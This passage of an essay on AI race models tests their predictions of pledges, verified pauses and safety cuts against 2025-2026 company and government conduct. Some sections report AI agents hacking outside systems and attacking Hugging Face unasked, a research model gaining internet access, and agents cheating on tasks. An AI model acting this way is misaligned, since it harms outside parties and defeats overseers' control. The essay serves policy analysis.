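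Liability's effect on safety is uncertain even for ordinary accidents. In Tsoy's model, making the AI provider liable gives firms a direct reason to invest in safety but also lowers the profits that pay for it. The provider may also recover the cost through higher fees. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports mixed evidence from other industries, where more liability has sometimes had little or no effect on product safety.

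Minimum safety standards can go wrong in a similar way. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. A badly designed minimum can lower overall safety, because the builder leaves safety work to the other company when the law requires that company to do it. Better-designed rules can improve safety and leave both companies better off.

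Competitors can also punish each other. In Han and colleagues' evolutionary model, safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Punishing takes effort, so it slows the punisher too. In the table, an unsafe developer starts out 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and punishment reduces both developers' speeds by the same amount.

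| Speed each loses | Punisher's speed | Unsafe rival's speed | Chance of a setback above which imitation favours the punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 71% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 33% |

A negative speed means the punisher loses earlier work. Punishment on these terms removes the whole dilemma zone (33% to 78%) only when it holds both developers back so much that neither can finish.

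Punishment that slows the punisher much less than the rival has the opposite problem. If it slows the punisher by 0.3 and the rival by 1, the punisher becomes the faster of the two, and caution spreads even when setbacks are rare. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, because developers would earn more by taking risks when the chance of a setback is below 33%. Their measure leaves out harm to the public, so their objection is weaker where a setback could be catastrophic.

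Rewarding safe developers avoids over-regulation. One safe developer might reward another by sharing knowledge or staff. If this adds 1 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.5 from the helper's, the 78% threshold falls to 67%. But developers that accept help without giving any do better than those that help, so helpers tend to die out. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments when the danger is clearly high.

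### Pledges that depend on rivals' pledges

A company that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do makes it easier for them to overtake it. A conditional pledge binds the company only if its rivals make the same promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such pledges to the evolutionary model of the race. Developers that refuse to sign are not punished for taking risks, but those that sign and then cheat may be.

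Suppose the chance of a setback is 60%. Two developers that keep the pledge get 1 each, and two reckless ones get 0.6 each. A developer that refuses to sign releases its rival from the pledge, so it gets 0.6 instead of the 1.2 it could get against a rival that was always careful. If nobody cheats, signing is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a setback is above 33%, which covers the whole dilemma zone. Below 33%, developers refuse to sign and take risks openly, so the pledge does not over-regulate them.

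Agreements are vulnerable to cheats, developers that sign and then race. A cheat would get a payoff of 1.2 if nobody punished it. If its rival can slow it by 1 while slowing itself by 0.3, the cheat loses the race and gets almost nothing. If punishing also slows the rival by 1, the cheat still wins, though slowly, and some cheats survive in the simulations. If a regulator punishes cheats instead, careful developers don't have to slow themselves to do it.

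Han and colleagues also warn that heavy regulation is harder on small start-ups and can leave a few big companies dominating the market. A start-up that could not afford the precautions could refuse a voluntary pledge, but its refusal would also release its rivals from the pledge. Pledges are therefore harder to arrange in a larger group. If four rivals each have an independent 80% chance of signing, the chance that all four sign is 41%.

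In the model, developers can also see within one round whether a rival has cheated, whereas real companies can hide much of their work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that these work in the long term.

### Checking that rivals have stopped

Audits can reduce how much the parties to a pledge have to trust each other. Under Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities.

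*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much monitoring such a pause needs. In its main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development and both get 1. Cheating therefore pays only if the chance of discovery is below

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) = 32%

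Inspectors can remove the incentive to cheat without being nearly certain of catching a country that cheats, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Monitoring has to detect a secret programme before it overtakes the paused leader. At the start of the pause, a laggard six months behind needs 12 months to overtake. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme started after one year would need only 8.6 months, and one started after two years would need 5.7. Monitoring has to become more intensive as this time shrinks, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating.

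| Change to the example | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 months |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| The laggard has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

In the main example, the laggard is more likely to cheat because it needs less and less time to overtake the leader. If the leader also needs less and less time to gain a decisive advantage, it may become the more likely one to cheat, and the pause may last only 12.4 months. These figures depend on illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, but they suggest that a five-year pause like Plan A's would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on the growth of computing power.

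The threat to resume racing must also be believable. If a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so inspections would not deter cheating. Six months of safety research would make racing safe enough for the threat to be believable, but at the example's monitoring costs, cooperation would then last only until month 10.4. Extreme danger can therefore make an agreement more valuable but also harder to enforce.

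Governments may also fear that inspectors will steal secrets, a risk that the calculation leaves out. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers how joint safety research could leak sensitive information, help a rival catch up or let it plant a backdoor in shared software. The paper concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories of the *Pacing the Frontier* statement want the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require.

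### Stopping, merging and assisting

A racer could also promise to leave the race and help the leader. Suppose three companies have capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.6 in the 2013 model, everyone knows these capabilities, and enmity is 0.5. The second company is only 0.3 behind, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the second company's expected payoff is 0.3. If the second company dropped out, the leader could take full precautions, and the second company's expected payoff would rise to 0.5 even if nobody paid it to stop.

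However, the promise is hard to keep. Once the leader has adopted full precautions, the second company could return with a safety level just below 0.7 and win, raising its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.7. The leader would expect this and stay reckless. Assisting the leader helps because a company that has handed over its staff and computing power cannot easily return. A merger goes further, but it has to include the second-placed company. If the leader merged with the weakest company instead, and its own capability did not change, its closest rival would still be 0.3 behind.

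Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest in *The IAEA Solution* that an altruistic outside organisation could promise to help whichever racer is safest. The promise alone might keep everyone careful, without the organisation ever having to spend anything. For this to work, the organisation would have to be able to tell who was safest and offer enough help to change who wins.

Antitrust law, which prevents companies from colluding against their customers, is an obstacle to mergers and to some agreements. Askell and colleagues reply that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research and products, and that competition does not serve society well when it harms people outside the market. This is a good defence of shared safety standards or joint safety research, but a weaker one of a joint delay or a merger, which would leave customers with fewer products and could protect the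 merged company from new rivals. Government approval could remove the legal obstacle, but not these disadvantages.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager study a bargain modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In their model, two states can fund research in each period. Research may produce a discovery, or an accident that hurts both states, and at some unknown point a discovery leads to transformative AI. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

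In this bargain, the leader shares its older discoveries but is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents the laggard would have caused. In one example, the bargain holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks the deal, because it could still win | Would keep the deal |
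| 2 | Keeps the deal | Keeps the deal |
| 3 or more | Would keep the deal | Stops sharing, because the laggard is little threat |

Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. If losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal whatever the gap, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it never shares. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because a laggard that far behind would rather accept the deal or give up than race.

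*The IAEA Solution* explains why a deal may never begin if the leader offers the laggard money instead of knowledge in exchange for not racing. The laggard can foresee that the leader will eventually stop paying, so it would start racing before then, and the leader can foresee that too.

The laggard could cheat by doing research in secret, and the leader by hiding discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold even when one side cannot monitor the other at all. Secret research is less tempting, for example, when transformative AI is probably far off, or when accidents are damaging and would expose the cheating.

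The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is their main historical case. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and accepted the treaty only after it guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The bargain may not be the only reason, since alliances also protected many of these countries. Some studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

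AI could make this problem worse, because knowledge that improves an ordinary product may also help a laggard build the technology it has renounced. The bargain also requires the laggard to accept that its rival will eventually win. A state that expected the winner to dominate it might refuse, however far behind it was. The model also has only two states, so nobody else can enter the race. A third state that could reach transformative AI would need its own bargain, and the leader's lead over it would have to be small enough for the leader to fear it but large enough to discourage it from racing.

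## Do companies and states behave as the models predict?

The predictions of race models can be compared only roughly with what companies and governments have done. Nobody can observe how the past few years would have gone with fewer competitors, and a company that fears its rivals may act much like one that fears lawsuits or is about to sell shares. So behavior supports a model only if it would have been unlikely without the race.

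| Prediction | Reason in the models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Close rivals cut safety | A leader with a small lead can't afford many precautions | Companies test for longer as rivals draw level |
| Laggards take more risk | They have little to lose if they mind losing enough | Trailing companies are as careful as leaders |
| More competitors mean less safety | Each is less likely to win and so to suffer from its own corner-cutting | Precautions spread as companies enter |
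| Restraint by one does not last | A company that slows alone loses ground | A company holds back for many months while rivals advance |
| Racers slow if rivals visibly do | Each expects the other to resume racing if it cheats | Rivals use a visible pause to overtake |

### Testing times and release dates

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. GPT-4 had no close rival when it came out, but by 2025 several companies had models about as good as OpenAI's. The 2013 model predicts a change in this direction when a leader's lead shrinks. Release dates also suggest that companies watch each other. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

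OpenAI attributed the shorter tests to having automated many of them. Later models were also often smaller steps from ones the company had already examined. Test dates could help separate the effects of automation from those of competitive pressure. Automation should shorten testing steadily, whatever rivals are doing, while competitive pressure should shorten it most when a rival is about to launch. Companies do not publish the start and end dates of their tests, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

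A later case has the same weakness. On September 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The executives may have been in a hurry, or they may have misjudged the danger. Internal messages mentioning a rival's schedule would be evidence that the race influenced them.

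White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic also decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The company may have wanted to save time, but it may also have been wary of giving a foreign agency access after the American government's June order to cut off foreign users, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes. If Anthropic wanted to save time, it would probably have given American testers less time too.

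### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote, on the grounds that if a rival was already creating a serious risk, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small.

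This is close to Tan's argument that a shared danger doesn't affect a racer's decision when its rival will deploy anyway. If several companies reason this way, the least careful one can lead all the others to loosen their safeguards. A clause like this could instead discourage recklessness, as the threat to resume racing does in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but only if the reckless company would mind its rivals becoming reckless too. A company that has fallen behind and expects to lose might not mind.

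In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Four months later, the company similarly argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*).

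Of the conduct described here, Anthropic's decision comes closest to the prediction that one racer's restraint does not last, and the company's stated reason matches the explanation in the models. However, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause rather than an actual pause.

Anthropic may have dropped its promise for reasons other than competition. Investors can sue a company that breaks a public promise, and Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months after dropping its own. Some supporters of such commitments had also hoped mainly to show regulators what workable rules might look like, and had never expected a company to stop alone for long. The details of the policy help somewhat in telling these reasons apart, since lawyers worried about liability would want to soften every firm promise, while a company worried about rivals would remove the ones that could slow it down. The best test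 would come if rivals made the same promise, since a company that had dropped it only because of competition should then be willing to restore it.

### Are the laggards less careful?

Independent ratings give some support to the prediction about laggards. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, a panel of experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta, which were further behind, got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek got an F. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

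But these companies may be less careful for reasons other than being behind. A company with more money and better researchers can build stronger models and also do more safety work. The index relied heavily on what companies published, so it underrates companies that do careful work but say little about it. Gray Swan measured models' behaviour, not companies' precautions, and two Google models had rates of 8.0% and 62.8%, a larger difference than that between most companies.

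Anthropic also fits the prediction poorly. It had the best grade in July 2025, when OpenAI still earned far more revenue, and by September 2026 it was ahead, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). If position determined caution, Anthropic should have been most reckless in the earlier period, yet it dropped its pause commitment while it was gaining on OpenAI. Low enmity could explain its earlier caution, because a laggard that doesn't greatly mind a rival's safe success has little reason to gamble. The founders' convictions could also explain it. Researchers could learn more by checking whether companies' precautions change after they change places than by looking at a single ranking. The laboratory evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is also weak.

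The effect of having more competitors is harder to test, because capabilities, public attention and regulation grew at the same time. Written precautions have spread as companies entered the race. In May 2024, for example, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. This is the opposite of what a simple reading of the models suggests, although a framework is weak evidence of how much safety a company gives up when a deadline approaches.

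Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how competition might improve safety through what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the race models' terms, safety then helps a company win because it attracts staff. Amodei concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

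Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races, and that the "top" is still far from safe enough. He also suspects that candidates who want a job at Anthropic say what they think it wants to hear, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits value. The two views could both be right about different practices. If recruitment is the main force, we should expect rivals to copy even precautions that slow them down. If the pressure to race is stronger, we should expect them to copy only precautions that take little time.

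### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's behaviour in the late summer of 2026 looks harder to reconcile with a race. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It then dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this pause and the stricter controls the company then introduced.

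None of these decisions depended on a rival doing the same. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, no company would make them. But the pauses were short, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned. The pauses show that a company will stop briefly when it sees a specific problem, but not that it would hold back for long while a rival pulled ahead.

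OpenAI also has commercial reasons to stop. A model that deceives its users is a poor product, and OpenAI could be liable for damage to the outside systems that its models attacked. Both would make restraint profitable even without any fear of a catastrophe. Telling these motives apart would require a case in which a company held back, for several months, a model that was popular with testers and safe for customers but dangerous to everybody else. The company's own liability and sales would not fully explain that delay. OpenAI later said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but judging how much would require figures for the length of each delay.

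### The pacing episode of 2026

During the same months, the leading companies argued in public about slowing down together. In June, Anthropic had proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development that would let companies show they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described it as part of a longer strategy that also included defence work and political advocacy. The analysis noted that the pause would depend on laboratories in several countries taking part, which in practice meant both the United States and China.

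Amodei and Kaplan signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked for the option to slow down but did not commit their companies to using it. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools for a slowdown before the government became involved.

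On September 12, Amodei called outright for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an accident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws might be able to take over the entire internet.

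His plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreements with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Rivals responded quickly. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised to do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the proposal, and Hassabis said its direction was correct but that parts of it needed more thought. Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thought some of the coordination would be legally difficult without government support. If the government granted an exemption and the companies still did not agree on limits, that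 would suggest antitrust law had been a convenient excuse rather than a real obstacle.

This reaction also bears on Tan's prediction that a warning shot would not slow a race unless governments changed the payoffs. An accident led the head of one leading company to call for a slowdown, and others agreed within days, before any new law. This is only modest evidence against Tan, because most of them offered support but no delays. It fits better with Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in which a higher estimate of the danger can make joint pacing possible.

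Critics saw other motives. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares, and had been telling people about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leader gains if everyone slows down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused the company of wanting rules that would hold back its competitors, and others suspected that warnings about its own products were a form of marketing (To Vima). These motives explain Musk's support less well, since xAI was behind, though a laggard may also want the leader to slow down. What a company accepts for itself is better evidence of its motives than what it recommends to others. A leader that mainly wanted to protect its position would favour rules that burden newcomers and resist those that limit its own best models.

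### What did the accord require?

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its terms appear in Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company that trains and deploys the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

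- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. His vice president also said that working with companies was preferable to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

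None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and in Gan's model a speed limit has a far larger effect than required safety work. The outside auditors could still matter, because any later limit would need someone to check that companies comply. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks treated it as a success in itself.

The day's other events pointed towards faster development. OpenAI presented new products, including a more independent personal assistant. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic aimed for a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose existential risks. Altman, however, said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could make confident safety decisions. That is a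 real sacrifice if he meant it, although a company can also delay an offering because it expects a better price later. When OpenAI sells shares, and what has changed in its safety work by then, should show which reason explains the delay.

The companies may have signed the accord to avoid stricter rules. If so, they would probably oppose laws that make the same controls mandatory. If they signed because each was afraid to take on the burden alone, they would probably welcome such laws, which would bind the others too. Amodei already supports such laws. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pace the most advanced development as a whole. He also opposed using a federal law to stop states from going further or to weaken companies' liability.

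### Limits, delays and disclosures

In November, Pachocki published a record of how OpenAI's models had improved since GPT-3.5, measured by pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measures, and that each company not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

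On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Landymore reported that Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the models' security and alignment, and was not a response to a particular incident. The company would also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research on improving later ones. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

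Anthropic replied on December 4 with Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's loss curve "in kind" and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan had doubts about using loss as a limit, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, where models acquire many of their skills, and because companies could game it. A limit on loss alone would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

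This exchange is the best evidence yet that racers respond to each other's restraint. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators, and Anthropic matched OpenAI's disclosure. Both steps also make hidden progress easier to see, which in Fudenberg and Koh's second model helps rivals keep to a slower pace. But the companies have so far matched each other in openness, not in speed. OpenAI did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's on November 30, and both companies had released stronger models earlier that month. Only a few days have passed since then, which is too little time for a fair test.

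Concern for reputation could explain the disclosures equally well, because each company looks bad if only the other is open. How a company responds to a rival's sacrifice would distinguish the two explanations. For example, if OpenAI postponed a training run and gave Anthropic's delay as the reason, the decision would be hard to explain as public relations.

### How much did the restraint cost?

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how large these sacrifices were. With its illustrative numbers, a lab that arrives a month later loses 2.75% of its stake in the race. The next table applies this rate to three decisions, assuming that each day of restraint delays the lab by a full day.

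| Decision | Length | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 1.0% of its stake |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in research | 14 days | 1.3% |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 3.8% |

These are probably overestimates, since staff can do other useful work in the meantime. Even if they are accurate, a selfish lab would accept the six-week delay if it raised the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 50% to 52%. The decisions are therefore compatible with the race models without assuming altruism. A company that paused for a year would lose about a third of the stake, and the models predict that a company acting alone would refuse to do so.

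The 14-day wait drew particular criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and the new rule to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. If it took six more generations of models to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes it might, the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei had suggested starting with 60 to 90 days for each model if the whole industry took part. He calls the shorter wait an experiment and a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer over time. One would expect a company to propose a longer wait for the whole industry than for itself if it will accept more delay under a common rule than alone.

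Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to a photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and the company revealed the delay 11 days later. That was too late to advertise the share offering to investors, but the timing was convenient if the delay was likely to worry them. It would help to know when the company made the decision and whether its prospectus mentioned the possibility of a delay.

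A shortage of computing power could also have postponed the training run. Anthropic could settle this by showing how it used the computers reserved for November. Its explanation would be convincing if it used them for security and alignment research. If it used them for reinforcement learning on existing models, the delay might have slowed its progress very little.

### Do the United States and China respond to each other?

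A similar test for states is whether each changes course when the other does. Investment figures show little sign of this. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. If American companies were reacting mainly to Chinese spending, they would have had no reason to spend almost 12 times as much. Customer demand and competition among American companies are better explanations.

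One announcement can also follow another closely without being a response to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and a day later Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. The partners must have been planning it long before R1 came out. Within days the state-owned Bank of China announced at least 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry over five years. This might have been a response to Stargate, but China had already declared in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. Drafts of the bank's plan from before the Stargate announcement would show whether Stargate changed the amount.

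Export controls provide clearer evidence. On December 2, 2024, the United States tightened limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. By November both governments had suspended several of their measures for a year. Each side reacted to the other within days, both when escalating and when backing down. But they were bargaining over trade, and neither offered to develop AI more slowly.

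American concessions on chips come closer to testing how a rival reacts, as the spiral model requires. The United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again in July 2025 and said in December that it would permit the stronger H200. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and kept pushing them towards Chinese chips, rather than relaxing in return. This suggests that China's drive for self-sufficiency no longer depends on the latest American decision. China may also have doubted that the concession would last, which is plausible after several reversals. China's response to a concession that the United States could not easily withdraw would distinguish between these explanations.

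In October 2026, China proposed its own limits on exports of 23 AI technologies, while saying that most AI technology would stay freely exportable (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). The proposal resembles American policy, but China might have made it without the American example, to keep its best technology at home or prevent misuse.

Neither China nor the United States has offered a slowdown in AI development that the other could match. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering" and said the country had no plans to slow down. The White House also opposes a slowdown because it does not want to lose its lead over China. The American government has meanwhile increased its use of AI against its rivals. Anthropic reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to support offensive cyber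 operations.

Both governments have nevertheless done a little more than their public statements suggest. The head of China's Ministry of State Security warned in September that AI could threaten the Communist Party, and in the same month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Fear of accidents explains the hotline better than a change in the race does, because a hotline would not slow either side down.

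Amodei favors some restraint at home while putting pressure on competitors abroad. He supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips, and thinks that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a larger lead does let the leader take more precautions. But the policy would also protect American companies from Chinese competitors, so Anthropic's support for it is weak evidence about its motives. Accepting a longer delay at home once the controls had widened the lead would be stronger evidence.

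No one yet knows whether China would slow down if the United States did. A few weeks' delay at one company is too small for Chinese officials to notice or trust. To find out, the United States would have to hold its leading companies to a limit that Chinese officials could verify, and keep it in place long enough to see whether China changed its plans for data centres and training runs.

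## How much can these models tell us?

Several race models fit what companies and states have done, so that record cannot show which model is right. But models can be useful for more than accurate prediction. Clarke and Primo, in *Modernizing Political Science*, argue that political scientists should also judge a model by how useful it is for a particular purpose. In a later book they compare models to maps. A map of an underground railway shows where to change trains but is a poor guide to walking distances. In *A Model Discipline*, a review of that book, Lauderdale (2012) finds the book's larger points compelling but disagrees with its view of what to demand of theory.

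Nearly any model is useful for something, so this standard helps only if the purpose is clear. A race model can show that something is possible, predict the direction of an effect, or estimate its size.

### Possibility, direction and size

A single consistent example is enough to show that something is possible. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms keep racing even though each expects to end up worse off as a result. This refutes the claim that no sensible company would do so, but it does not show that any real company is in that position. Fudenberg and Koh similarly refute the claim that only governments can slow a race by describing firms that slow down to protect their own profits. The two results are compatible because each shows only what can happen.

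A prediction about direction should hold under reasonable changes in the assumptions. The claim that lower enmity never adds to the danger is fairly robust, since it holds both in the 2013 model and in the dynamic race of Stafford and colleagues. Claims about the number of competitors are less robust. In Gan's model, a fourth lab makes the others race faster if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the reduction in cumulative hazard needed to persuade a lab to wait a month falls from 8.3% to 8.0%, and labs race slightly more slowly.

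Agreement between models is weak support for their conclusions when one model builds on another. Bova and colleagues suggest that their conclusions may hold in a wide family of similar models because the 2013 model they extend is so simple. That is plausible, but models in the same family can share mistakes.

Estimating the size of an effect is the hardest use of these models, because it requires values for parameters that nobody has measured, such as enmity. The head of a company has reasons to exaggerate or play down how bad a rival's success would be. In the earlier game between two equal racers, a racer might think that racing while its rival pauses carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the rival does pause, the racer should race if its enmity is 0.6 but pause if it is 0.2.

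The risk of catastrophe is no easier to measure, because a catastrophe that ends the race can happen only once. Gan's figures of 75% and 25% for full-speed development are well above the medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Gan argues that the risk of full-speed development should be higher than general estimates of AI risk. This is reasonable, but the figure is still a matter of judgement.

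### Fitting a model and testing it

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its results match selected facts or targets. In lecture notes on macroeconomics, Wang (2024) contrasts it with statistical estimation, which starts from data and searches for the economic world most likely to have produced them. In calibration, theory helps determine which measurements are appropriate. Wang regards the two methods as complementary.

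Matching a calibration target is not evidence that a model is right if the model could have matched other targets too. Gan fitted a contest sensitivity of 0.075 to reproduce an assumed 50% share of computing power for capability research, but a value of 0.061 would have produced a 25% share, and 0.082 would have produced 75%.

The next table shows what happens in Gan's model when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

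| Change | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Contest half as sensitive to arrival dates | 8% | 49% |
| Contest twice as sensitive | 95% | 81% |
| Prize is 25% of the labs' total stakes instead of 50% | 8% | 49% |
| Safety research 25% less productive | 95% | 89% |
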